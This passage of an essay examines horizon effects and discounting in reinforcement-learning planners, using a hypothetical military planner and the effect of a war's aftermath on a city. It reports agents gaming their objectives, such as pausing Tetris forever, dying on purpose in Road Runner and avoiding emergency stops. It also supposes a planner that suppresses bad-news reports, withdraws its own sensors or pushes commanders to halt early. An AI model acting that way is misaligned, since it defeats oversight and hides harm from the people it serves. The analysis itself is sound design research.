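A 2013 program that played old Nintendo games avoided an ending more directly. It tried sequences of button presses and kept those that raised numbers in the game's memory that had also risen when a person played. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. AGAMOTTO's squad agent, which collected points for approaching an enemy it never fought, may be a recent example of the same behavior.

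An agent may also use an ending to start again. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to die on purpose in the Atari game *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment sent it back to part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on the harder Level 2.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches an agent in training and can press an emergency stop. When the learning code treated a stop as termination, the agent avoided stops above all else and its success rate collapsed. The stop carried no penalty of its own, but it cut off all later reward. Treating the stop as a truncation fixed the problem. The same coding choice would arise for a commander's order to halt. A planner might learn to avoid whatever prompts a halt, including honest reports of bad news, if halting cuts off future rewards, or to provoke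 a halt if each day carries a penalty.

An agent may end an episode early because it hasn't learned what continuing is worth, even if its objective is sound. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) uses a small grid where a pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. Reaching either ends the episode. The best policy heads for the pit only if the pit's reward is above 7.774. With the pit's reward set at 5, the agent still ended in the pit in all ten runs, because it kept falling in before it could learn what the goal was worth. A combat planner that always picks a quick truce may likewise never have reached a settlement in training. If so, raising the reward for settlements would do little until it reached one. Comparing the agent with the best possible policy shows whether the objective or the learning is at fault, but this is practical only in small problems.

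Language models can stop early too. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models run experiments to discover hidden rules and then submit an answer. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-235b averaged about 99 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed, but only 25 when it could choose when to stop, and its score fell by 6.44 points. In another task, the same change cut DeepSeek-V3's tool calls from 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly. Training may have given these models, all from 2025 or earlier, a habit of stopping early.

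*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) presents a two-model game in which the episode ends as soon as either model attacks. Attacking an opponent who does nothing is the best outcome, and the victim can't retaliate because the game is over. Four models played 80 games in each version. An attack ended 65% of games when the number of periods was unknown, and every game when the prompt said there were ten. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers, so the models couldn't calculate the value of another peaceful period.

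### Testing whether the fighting is over

A programmer who needs a yes-or-no test for the end of combat might choose "no engagements for 14 days". A settlement would pass this test, but so would a lull or an enemy's move to the next province. The test resembles a quiescence search that looks only at captures.

The United States had a dispute over such a test in 2026. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts military action must end hostilities within 60 days of notifying Congress, unless lawmakers approve an extension. According to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, the deadline for the war with Iran was May 1. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reports that President Trump told Congress that day that the hostilities had "terminated", on the grounds that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire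 on April 7. The US blockade of Iran continued, and in a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine, senators objected that it was itself a form of hostilities and that both sides had kept using lethal force.

On May 7, US aircraft struck an Iranian port and a coastal city. A US official said that this did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). In July the president notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on July 7. The notice opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

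By the president's account of April, the ceasefire would have passed a 14-day test on April 21. It would have failed a 30-day test on the last day if the test counted the May strikes, and it would not have passed any test in April that counted the blockade. The new window in July also resembles the *Road Runner* agent's return to Level 1. If a planner's score reset with each round of fighting, the July fighting would count against a new episode, and the April ceasefire would keep its good score.

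The table uses invented figures to apply two versions of the test to the planner that predicts 60 more days of fighting. The planner incurs a penalty of 1 unit for each day until the test passes, plus any one-off penalty. Any new engagement restarts the count of quiet days.

| How the fighting stops | What happens | Cost, 14-day test | Cost, 180-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lull | 20 quiet days while both sides resupply, then 60 days of fighting | 14 | 260 |
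| Displaced enemy | 15 units and 5 days to drive the enemy out; 60 quiet days, then 40 days of fighting | 34 | 300 |
| Settlement | 5 units of concessions and 30 days of fighting during talks, then peace | 49 | 215 |
| Enemy destroyed | 60 days of fighting, then peace | 74 | 240 |

Under the 14-day test, the planner chooses the lull. If it instead earned 1 unit per day, it could keep the episode open indefinitely by firing one shot every thirteen days.

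### Making the test harder to exploit

Continuing to score through a longer waiting period makes the settlement the cheapest choice in the table. It also helps the city if the score includes residents' losses, because Plan S is cheaper by day 180. However, the simulation has to run much longer.

A waiting period also ends, so the horizon effect can return. Suppose the planner can pay an enemy militia 20 units to stay quiet for 180 days. The total cost is 200 units, less than the 215 for a settlement, but the militia can start fighting again on day 181.

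Designers can also put the test beyond the planner's control. A planner that supplies its own reports could pass the test by withdrawing the drones that detect engagements. Independent observers would prevent this, especially if they counted attacks by any party anywhere in the theater. But the planner's job is to affect how much fighting there is, so it could still arrange a lull.

If the test is itself a trained program, the planner may find cases it misses. Saunders and colleagues trained a program to block their *Road Runner* agent from dying on Level 1. The blocker stopped the agent's usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames of play the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner and die there without being blocked. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels and then retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

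Under NATO and US doctrine, the people above the field commander decide when an operation ends. They can consider things that an engagement count leaves out, such as whether the enemy is rearming. But a planner penalized for each day an operation lasts would still gain from persuading them to stop early. Continuing to score the planner after their decision would reduce that incentive.

A third remedy is to make the final reward depend on how the fighting ended. Under the 14-day test, the settlement's final reward would have to be more than 35 units higher than the lull's for the settlement to score higher overall. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias in their imitation agents by learning a reward for the final state, but their method represents every final state identically. It can remove a general bias toward ending early or late, but it would give a settlement and a lull the same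 final reward.

On day 14, the engagement record looks the same for both, so the test would need other evidence, such as a signed agreement or a withdrawal of heavy weapons. Even then, the planner might seek a signature from a faction that can't deliver peace. Giving the reward only after the waiting period would reduce the incentive to do this.

Rewarding a good ending also doesn't account for the condition of the city, since Plans F and S could both lead to the same settlement.

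## What discounting does to the costs of the aftermath

If the objective discounts later costs, the planner may still choose Plan F even when the city's condition is scored for all 120 months after the ceasefire. At a discount factor of 0.99 a day, a cost one year away counts for about 2.6% of its size, and a cost two years away for less than a thousandth. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from the fighting and the first few months of peace, although the objective includes ten years of power cuts.

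### The effective horizon

Researchers describe the reach of a discounted objective by its effective horizon:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The planning horizon for a discount factor $\gamma$ is the sum of the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, so an endless reward of 1 unit per step is worth as much as the same reward over that many undiscounted steps. A factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps and a factor of 0.999 gives 1,000. *POMRL* (2022), which studies agents that plan further ahead as they gain experience, measures planning horizons this way.

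With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the hundredth still carry about 37% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure of the horizon, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the weight. With the same discount factor, covering 99% of the weight takes 459 steps.

Both measures count steps, and the designer of the simulator decides how long a step lasts. The table shows what a factor of 0.99 means for different steps:

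| Length of one step | Effective horizon | Weight of a cost one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | Practically zero |
| 1 hour | About 4 days | Practically zero |
| 1 day | 100 days | 2.6% |
| 1 month | 8 years and 4 months | 89% |
| 1 year | 100 years | 99% |

Some developers set the discount factor based on the number of steps in an episode. *XQCfD* (2026), which uses existing data to speed up training, sets the effective horizon to one-fifth of the episode but keeps the factor between 0.95 and 0.995. For the city in monthly steps, this rule gives a factor of about 0.96 and an effective horizon of two years. In hourly steps, the factor reaches its cap of 0.995, so the effective horizon is only 200 hours.

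### The two plans with discounting

Plan S costs 40 units more in combat and saves 8 units in each later month. With a monthly factor of $\gamma$, it is the cheaper plan only if

$$8\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{120}) > 40$$

The 120 weights therefore have to add up to more than 5. Near the break-even point, months after the tenth year would add almost nothing, so the sum is very close to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The sum exceeds 5 when $\gamma$ is above 5/6, or about 0.833 a month. With 30-day months, this threshold is about 0.994 a day.

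| Daily factor | Cost of Plan F | Cost of Plan S | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 128 | 146 | F |
| 0.995 | 162 | 152 | S |
| 0.999 | 419 | 204 | S |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,300 | 380 | S |

With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the weights add up to only 2.84. Extending the objective from one year of aftermath to ten adds less than 1 unit to the cost of Plan F. An undiscounted objective that stopped six months after the ceasefire would lead to the better choice.

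Changing the length of a step can also reverse the choice. Suppose the simulator saves computing time by switching from daily to monthly steps once the fighting ends. If the designer leaves the factor at 0.99 per step, Plan F costs 794 and Plan S costs 279, so the planner chooses Plan S and spares the grid. To discount each day of the aftermath as before, the designer would have to lower the monthly factor to 0.74, and the planner would go back to Plan F. *AdaGamma* (2026) notes that most deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, relies on one fixed factor, although some methods let it vary with the state.

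Raising the discount factor can reverse a planner's choice and then reverse it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is better at very low and very high factors, and the right branch is better in between. An early withdrawal from a war could have the same pattern. Suppose it prevents 10 units of harm now, causes 30 units in ten months when fighting flares up, and prevents 40 units in five years by avoiding a long occupation. Withdrawal is the better choice for a planner that counts only the present and for one that doesn't discount, but not for one with a monthly discount factor of 0.95. Testing a planner only at the two extremes would miss the reversal.

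Raising the discount factor may also fail to change a learning agent's behavior. In *Planning or Learning* (2026), an agent decided when to maintain equipment whose bearings usually failed long after the agent's effective horizon, so preventing a failure was worth almost nothing compared with the immediate cost of maintenance. The agent allowed more failures than another learning agent, though its total cost was lower. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 left its behavior much the same. The paper presents discounting as a plausible but unproven explanation for this behavior, and notes that further exploration hardly changed the agent's policy once it had settled.

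### Discounting as a random ending

Suppose a planner doesn't discount, but the episode has a fixed chance $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. The chance of reaching step $k$ is $\gamma^{k-1}$, which is also the weight that discounting gives to the reward at that step, so the expected total reward equals the discounted return. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (Iida and Mori, 1996) starts from this known result and then considers endings whose probability changes over time.

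A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 a day acts as though there were a 1% chance each day that all further losses in the city would stop. This implies a 26% chance that they stop within the first month and a 97% chance that they stop within a year. The break-even factor of 0.833 a month corresponds to a one-in-six chance each month.

The staff can use this to check the discount factor against facts. Repairing the grid would end the monthly losses early, and a one-in-six chance of a full repair each month would justify the break-even factor, but a grid that takes years to rebuild would not. The chance that the war will end does not justify discounting the aftermath, because the aftermath begins when the war ends.

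Even when an ending is uncertain, a constant discount factor may describe it badly. Iida and Mori simulated a shop that orders stock for a product that may be discontinued. Usually the shop should order more at first if it expects the product to last longer. But for the most variable lifetimes they tested, the best first order was 5 items for every average lifetime from 2 to 50 periods, because an early end remained fairly likely. They also show that the best policy may have to change over time if the chance of ending does.

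Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent can't observe the time, a time limit appears to it as a chance of the episode ending at any moment. The agent can therefore learn to expect random endings that nobody intended. The apparent chance depends on what the agent does. If it stays in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps, the apparent chance of ending there is $1/T$ per step, but if it always leaves that state before the episode ends, the chance is zero.

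*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately builds in such a chance. The method multiplies the reward and the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and the action. A designer could lower this number whenever the agent breaks a rule, so that the agent loses future rewards. This would backfire with a planner whose score contains only costs, because breaking the rule would shrink its future costs.

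### Why developers keep the factor low

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps endless returns finite. It also guarantees that dynamic programming converges on the right values, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each round of calculation multiplies the largest remaining error by $\gamma$ or less. In the worst case, halving the error takes 69 rounds at a factor of 0.99, 693 rounds at 0.999, and about 8,600 rounds at the daily factor equivalent to a discount rate of 3% a year.

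Neural networks add a practical difficulty because they learn each value partly from their own estimates of later values. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common observation that lowering the discount factor makes learning much more stable, even when the task involves no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

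Some of this instability arises simply because the agent's inputs don't include the time left in the episode. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots with a time limit and a discount factor of 1. Without the remaining time as an input, agents often failed badly, because the same position led to very different returns early and late in an episode. Adding it greatly improved their results, so a developer could try that before lowering the discount factor.

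Developers also have reason to distrust a model's distant predictions. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that when an agent estimates its model of the world from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true horizon. With a longer horizon, more policies could be best under some version of the model, so the planner has more chances to choose one that looks good only because of the model's errors. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the best discount factor rises as the model becomes more accurate. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) found that a shorter horizon may help especially when the agent sees only part of the situation, as commanders usually do.

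Jiang and colleagues plan with the low factor but judge the resulting policy by the true one. They prove that the policy's loss is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the errors in the model, and the other is the largest possible reward multiplied by the difference between the two effective horizons. A rate of 3% a year gives an effective horizon of more than 12,000 days, compared with 100 days for a factor of 0.99 a day. With a gap that large, the limit guarantees almost nothing about the aftermath. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) also describes a lower factor as unworkable when a task is long and rewards are rare.

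A developer who needs a low discount factor for training can still compare the finished plans by their undiscounted totals. That would show that Plan S is cheaper, but only if training had produced something like Plan S.

### Average reward, Blackwell optimality and hyperbolic discounting

A constant factor is the most common form of discounting because it is simple, as *AIXIjs* (2017) notes. Each of the several alternatives would affect a war plan differently.

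An average-reward objective measures the reward per step over an endless run:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N)$$

An average-reward objective treats distant months the same as early ones, but a one-time loss has no effect on an average over endless months. If the city's monthly losses lasted forever, Plan F would average −10 and Plan S −2, so the planner would choose S even if sparing the grid added a million units of loss in combat. If the losses stop after 120 months, both plans average zero and the planner is indifferent. The planner would therefore ignore the battle's casualties in both cases, and the aftermath as well in the second.

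David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962, which *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) examines for learning agents. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one at every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Plan S meets this standard because its discounted losses are lower at every factor above 0.833 a month. When the losses stop after a fixed time, the standard favors the plan with the lower undiscounted total, so it avoids the tie. When they last forever, any permanent reduction in losses, however small, outweighs any one-time loss. A planner that followed this standard would accept very heavy combat losses to reduce the city's losses by a thousandth of a unit a month.

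Hyperbolic discounting uses weights that fall quickly at first and slowly later. A common formula gives a cost $t$ steps away a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

where $k$ sets how fast the weights fall. Psychologists use it to describe people who intend to start saving next month and then don't. A planner that discounts this way can also reverse its preferences. The table takes $k = 1$, counts time in months, and assumes that a short attack ends the war:

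| When the planner compares the plans | Extra combat cost of Plan S | Later savings from Plan S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the attack | 5.7 | 22.7 | S |
| One month before the attack | 20 | 31.1 | S |
| At the attack | 40 | 35.0 | F |

The city is the same in every row. Long before the attack, the extra combat cost and the first months of savings are both far away, and the savings are larger. At the attack, the combat cost has its full weight. With a constant discount factor, moving the comparison six months earlier multiplies both columns by $\gamma^6$, so the choice stays the same.

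The plan a commander approved six months ahead would therefore spare the grid, but on the day the planner would recommend wrecking it. A binding order given in advance to leave the grid alone would prevent the switch. However, hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to distant costs. In this example, a cost forty years away has a weight of about 0.2%, compared with less than a millionth under a discount factor of 0.999 a day.

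### Public discount rates and veterans' care

Governments discount too, but far more slowly. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revoked its 2023 discounting guidance and reinstated *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), through its *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The reinstated circular sets a rate of 7% a year after inflation for public investments. If the options have the same benefits, as alternative defense systems often do, agencies compare costs using the Treasury's borrowing rate instead, which OMB (2026) puts at 1.6% for ten years and 2.0% for thirty.

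The UK cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the October 2026 budget, according to the University of York (2026). By comparison, a discount factor of 0.99 a day is equivalent to a rate of about 3,800% a year, and 0.999 a day to 44%.

At 7% a year, Plan F costs 970 units and Plan S costs 314. At 3%, they cost 1,138 and 348. Plan S is cheaper at both rates, so the choice of rate would matter only if the plans were closer in cost. If Plan S saved just 0.4 units a month, its savings would be worth 35 units at 7% and 41.5 units at 3%. Plan F would then be cheaper at 7%, the American rate, and Plan S would be cheaper at 3%, the British rate.

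OMB's guidance could exclude the residents for a different reason. Under the guidance, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. An analysis of a foreign city could follow the guidance and still leave the power cuts out of the main total, at any discount rate.

Some of a war's most delayed costs fall on the country that fights it. Bilmes (2011) found in *Current and Projected Future Costs of Caring for Veterans of the Iraq and Afghanistan Wars* that the cost of caring for veterans rises for several decades and peaks 30 to 40 years or more after a conflict. US disability payments to First World War veterans peaked in 1969, 51 years after the armistice, and payments to Second World War veterans peaked in the late 1980s.

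The post-9/11 wars appear to be following the same pattern. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, expects care for their veterans to be the wars' largest single long-term cost and to peak decades after they end. Spending on all US veterans rose from 2.4% of the federal budget in 2001 to 4.9% in 2020, even though the number of living veterans fell from 25.3 million to 18.5 million.

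A planner can affect some of this spending through how many soldiers are wounded or exposed to toxic smoke, but much of it depends on aging and on the benefits lawmakers approve. Suppose a plan saves 1 unit today but causes illness 30 years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts the plan if the illness costs less than about 2.4 units, and at 7%, if it costs less than about 7.6. With a discount factor of 0.999 a day, the planner accepts the plan if the illness costs less than about 57,000 units. The planner chose Plan S at that factor only because the city's losses begin soon after the ceasefire.

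### Whether to discount harm to people

Hardly anyone would defend a rate of 44% a year for public decisions, but people disagree about whether to discount harm to people at all. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the UK Treasury, breaks the old British rate of 3.5% into three parts. Two percentage points reflect economic growth, one reflects the risk of catastrophe, and the remaining half point is pure time preference, which gives less weight to well-being simply because it comes later.

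The case for discounting money is strong. Money invested today can pay for more care later, and an extra dollar is worth less to people who will be richer. The second argument depends on growth, so it would support a lower rate, or even a negative one, for a city whose residents were getting poorer. It also doesn't apply directly to death or injury, which is why the UK has used a lower rate of 1.5% for health. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the separate rate and instead raising the value placed on health by perhaps 2% a year, which would have much the same effect.

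A catastrophe would be an ending that comes at a random time. People who no longer exist can't suffer from a power cut, so discounting for this risk is reasonable if the risk is real. But the old British discount rate allowed 1% a year for it, whereas a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 a day allows 1% every day.

Pure time preference is the most disputed part of the discount rate. Critics argue that when a harm happens makes no moral difference, since a mine that kills a farmer in ten years does as much harm as one that kills a farmer today. Freeman and Groom note that some approaches to welfare set pure time preference at zero and discuss fairness separately, while others use a positive rate, although there is little good evidence on what the public prefers. They recommend keeping it at 0.5%.

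One argument against a zero discount rate for lives is that a government that discounts money but not deaths could always justify waiting. If money grows in the meantime, the same budget can save slightly more people each year the government waits. OMB avoids this inconsistency by discounting everything, including effects without a price, such as injuries prevented. The argument is weaker in the case of the attack on the city, because nobody can postpone the decision about the grid until after the attack.

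For a ten-year aftermath, pure time preference hardly matters. At 0.5% a year, it reduces a cost ten years away by 5%, and one fifty years away by 22%. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom recommend publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that people can debate fairness separately. A military planner could likewise list each plan's expected losses by month beside its score, so the staff would see the losses from the power cuts under each plan, whatever discount factor the planner used.

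## Putting a value on the state in which the fighting ends

The most direct way to fix an objective that stops at the ceasefire is to give each final state a nonzero terminal value. With the true values, −1,200 for Plan F and −240 for Plan S, the planner would choose Plan S without simulating anything after the ceasefire.

The estimate can be very rough. Plan S does 40 units worse than Plan F in combat and 960 better afterward, so the planner switches to Plan S once the estimate captures slightly more than 4% of the true difference afterward. An error that affects both plans equally doesn't change the choice. The planner would still choose Plan S if the estimator valued the city at −5,200 under Plan F and −4,240 under Plan S.

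### The learning target at the end of an episode

A reinforcement-learning agent improves its value estimates one step at a time. After each step it calculates a target $y$, and moves its estimate for the previous state toward that number. If the step led to a terminal state, the target is just the reward:

$$y = r$$

After any other step, the target includes the agent's current estimate $\hat{v}$ for the new state $s'$:

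$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s')$$

Researchers call the second version bootstrapping, because the agent uses one estimate to correct another. On the last day of fighting under Plan F, with no discounting and an accurate estimate, the first target is −100 and the second is −1,300.

Programmers commonly used the first target at time limits too. Pardo and colleagues argued that it should be used only when the task itself has ended, and that an agent meant to keep going should use the second target when time runs out. They called this partial-episode bootstrapping. Their simplest test is a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move loses 1 point, standing still loses none, and an episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as a real ending heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't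 get there in time. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent always heads for the goal worth 50, even from cells more than three steps away.

The agent can learn this because other episodes started closer to the goal. It first learns an accurate value for the cell next to the goal, then uses that value to estimate the neighboring cell's, and so on back across the grid.

Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When the agent could see the remaining time and only rewards earned in that time counted, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another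 task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for a single target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, averaging ten training runs for each robot under the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping helped most with the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. The choice of target has less effect on robots that usually fall over before the limit. Reda and colleagues add that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it out of their reports.

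The distinction is now built into standard tools. The separate signals that Towers and colleagues describe in Gymnasium determine which target the learning code uses. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors. Its users must supply the continuation value after a truncation, because the next state in memory belongs to the next episode. Code that ignored this would value a ruined city at the ceasefire as if it were the intact city at the start of the next simulated battle.

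Zehnder also takes care to count the continuation value exactly once. It is easy to double-count part of it when evaluating a war plan. If a planner simulates the first six months of the aftermath and then adds a terminal value for all 120 months, it counts 60 units of Plan F's losses twice.

### Where the estimate could come from

Relabeling the ceasefire as a truncation takes one line of code, but that alone does not protect the city. Training episodes that stop at the ceasefire contain no later rewards to learn from, so the agent's estimate of the ceasefire state's value stays at its initial value or, with a neural network, at whatever the network extrapolates from the fighting. Pardo and colleagues note more generally that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that when episodes are short, starting them from many different states is a good way to get such predictions.

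For the city, some episodes could therefore start on the first day of peace, with different parts of the grid, the water system and the hospitals already damaged. Ten thousand such episodes of 120 monthly steps would take 1.2 million steps, compared with the 70 million that Waytowich and colleagues used to train an agent for TigerClaw. Because these episodes contain no combat, a fairly simple model of the city's services could run them. The combat planner would then look up the learned value of each final state. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent can bootstrap in this way whenever it enters a well-known state, whatever the reason for stopping there.

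Somebody still has to build the model of the aftermath and supply the 10 and the 2. There are few wars to draw on, and records from one city may mislead about another. Hurricanes and earthquakes offer more evidence of what weeks without electricity do to a hospital, but repair crews after a natural disaster don't have to work among mines.

### Salvage values and repeated years

Operations researchers add a salvage value to the objective, crediting each unit of stock, machinery or staff left at the horizon. Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng used one to stop their factory from running its stock down to zero. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* shows that if demand in every period equals its long-run average, a short plan with the right credit results in the same orders as the best long-run plan. With uneven demand the match is no longer exact, but the method still beat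 two standard scheduling procedures in most of their tests.

The right credits are hard to find because, as Walker explains, they depend on what the leftovers would be worth in the endless problem, which the cutoff was meant to avoid solving. A bad guess can do more damage than no credit at all. Without a credit for the grid, the planner may wreck it to save a single unit, a mistake that raises total losses by up to 960 units. If the staff credited a working grid with 10,000 units, the planner would accept almost 10,000 units of extra combat losses to spare it, which could raise total losses by more than 9,000 units.

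R. C. Grinold looked for ways to avoid guessing the value of the final state. *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects* (1983) compares four methods and recommends dual equilibrium, although Grinold considers its lack of simplicity a major drawback. The method combines all periods after the horizon into one long final period, in which later needs count for less. Needs and supplies have to balance only in total, so a surplus in one distant year can cover a shortage in another, and the method somewhat underestimates the cost. Primal equilibrium, a related method, requires the years after the horizon to repeat the last one or grow from it at a steady rate. This rules out some good plans, so the method overestimates the cost, and the true minimum lies between the two estimates.

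Walker tested both corrections on the US Army's plan for enlistments and promotions. In the ordinary 20-year plan, two-year contracts jumped from 12% of enlistments in year 18 to 28% in year 19, because how soon those soldiers would leave no longer affected the model's results. Promotions to sergeant doubled in the final year. Under either correction, two-year contracts stayed at about 12% and the surge in promotions disappeared. The two estimates of the long-run cost were within 1% of each other, and the calculation took as little as twice the computing of an ordinary plan.

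Both methods still depend on a forecast of what happens after the horizon. Walker tested enlistment decisions that were best for an Army of constant size against ten years of 10% growth. Those decisions raised the total cost by 5% to 7%.

Commercial software uses a cruder version. PLEXOS, a program for planning power systems, assumes by default that the last year of the plan repeats forever, according to Energy Exemplar's *LT Plan End Effects Method*. The user must set a discount rate above zero, since the total would otherwise be infinite. Suppose a planner assumed that the city's first month of peace repeats forever, with a discount rate of 3% a year. It would estimate the losses after the fighting at about 4,050 units for Plan F and 810 for Plan S. The discounted losses over the actual 120 months are 1,038 and 208, so both estimates are about four times too high, but the planner would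 still choose the right plan.

The repeated period has to be one that could plausibly continue indefinitely. A combat planner that repeated the last day of fighting would be valuing an endless battle. Even the first month of peace is a doubtful choice, because it includes one-time jobs such as clearing rubble, which the formula would count again every month.

### Final states that a controller can hold

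Engineers who use receding-horizon control usually add two things to the end of the window, a terminal cost and a terminal constraint. At each step, the controller minimizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N) \quad \text{with } x_N \in X_f$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step in state $x_k$ with action $u_k$, $V_f$ is the terminal cost, and $X_f$ is the set of permitted final states. *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (2025) explains that the standard choice for $X_f$ is an invariant set, meaning that a known fallback controller can keep the system inside it without breaking any limits.

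The constraint ensures that a controller with an acceptable plan now will also have one at the next step. The controller can take the old plan, drop the step it has just carried out, and add one step of the fallback at the end. The new plan may not be the best, but it is always available. If each fallback step also reduces the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step, the predicted total keeps falling and the system settles at its target. An engineer has to check these properties for each system. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that an arbitrary large penalty is no substitute.

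Finding a suitable terminal set and cost is often difficult. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) replace both by having the controller plan $M$ steps beyond its normal window and multiplying the costs of those steps by a weight $\lambda$ of at least 1. Near the target, a large enough weight makes the extra steps work like a properly designed terminal cost. Raising the weight further extends the guarantee to more starting states.

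The same method works on the two plans. Over the fighting and the next three months, Plan F costs 130 units and Plan S costs 146, so the planner chooses F. If those three months count double, Plan F costs 160 and Plan S costs 152, so the planner chooses S. Multiplying the cost of the three months by 40 gives the full totals of 1,300 for Plan F and 380 for Plan S, because the three months then count as 120.

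The guarantees themselves don't carry over to war. Perez and colleagues assume that the controller has an exact model, that nobody is working against it, and that the system can rest at its target at no cost. In war, the enemy works against the planner, and a city under Plan S still loses 2 units a month.

The invariant set is useful anyway, because it closely resembles NATO's idea of a self-regulating end state. A staff could require every plan to end in a situation that somebody already knows how to maintain, with named police units, a fuel supply for the generators and a budget for the water company. A plan that achieved all its military objectives could still fail this requirement if nobody had a workable way to run the city afterward.

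### Predicting the long run from early signals

Economists and internet companies face a similar problem when they can't wait years for an experiment's results, so they look for surrogates, which are early measurements that predict the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several surrogates into one forecast. The method fits the forecast to older data that include both the surrogates and the final outcome, then applies it to a new experiment that has only the surrogates. In a California job-training experiment, employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

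Google used such a forecast to help decide how many advertisements to show. Showing more raises revenue at once, but users gradually learn to ignore them. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning by giving some users a different set of advertisements for a long period, then showing them and a comparison group the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from learning. The researchers then built a model that predicts the long-run effect from measurements available early on, such as the quality of the advertisements. Partly as a result, Google halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search.

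Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested how well early data guide decisions at Netflix, using the first 14 days of 200 past experiments to predict the effect at day 63. The conclusions matched those from the full period about 95% of the time, but the forecasts missed at least a fifth of the changes that the full data would have supported.

These companies can run hundreds of randomized experiments on millions of people and then wait to see whether the forecasts were right, which an armed force can't do. The forecasts also extend only four to six times as far as the early data. Predicting ten years of aftermath from the first six months would mean extending 20 times as far, and a planner choosing between plans before an attack has only a simulation of those six months.

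A surrogate also works only if the decision affects the final outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose that in past wars, cities with the lights on a month after the ceasefire did well over the next ten years because their grids had survived. A planner that earns credit for lit homes in the first month could wreck the grid and truck in generators, which would light the homes while the city went on losing 10 units a month.

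### Plans that look better than they are

A planner that searches for the highest score will favor plans whose aftermath is worse than the estimator predicts, as with the generators. The more plans it compares, the larger the error it is likely to find.

Suppose that every plan has the same true aftermath cost, and that the estimator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 units. The estimator is right on average, but the plan with the lowest estimate is not an average plan:

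| Plans compared | How much better the chosen plan looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | About 150 units |
| 100 | About 250 units |
| 1,000 | About 320 units |
| 1,000,000 | About 490 units |

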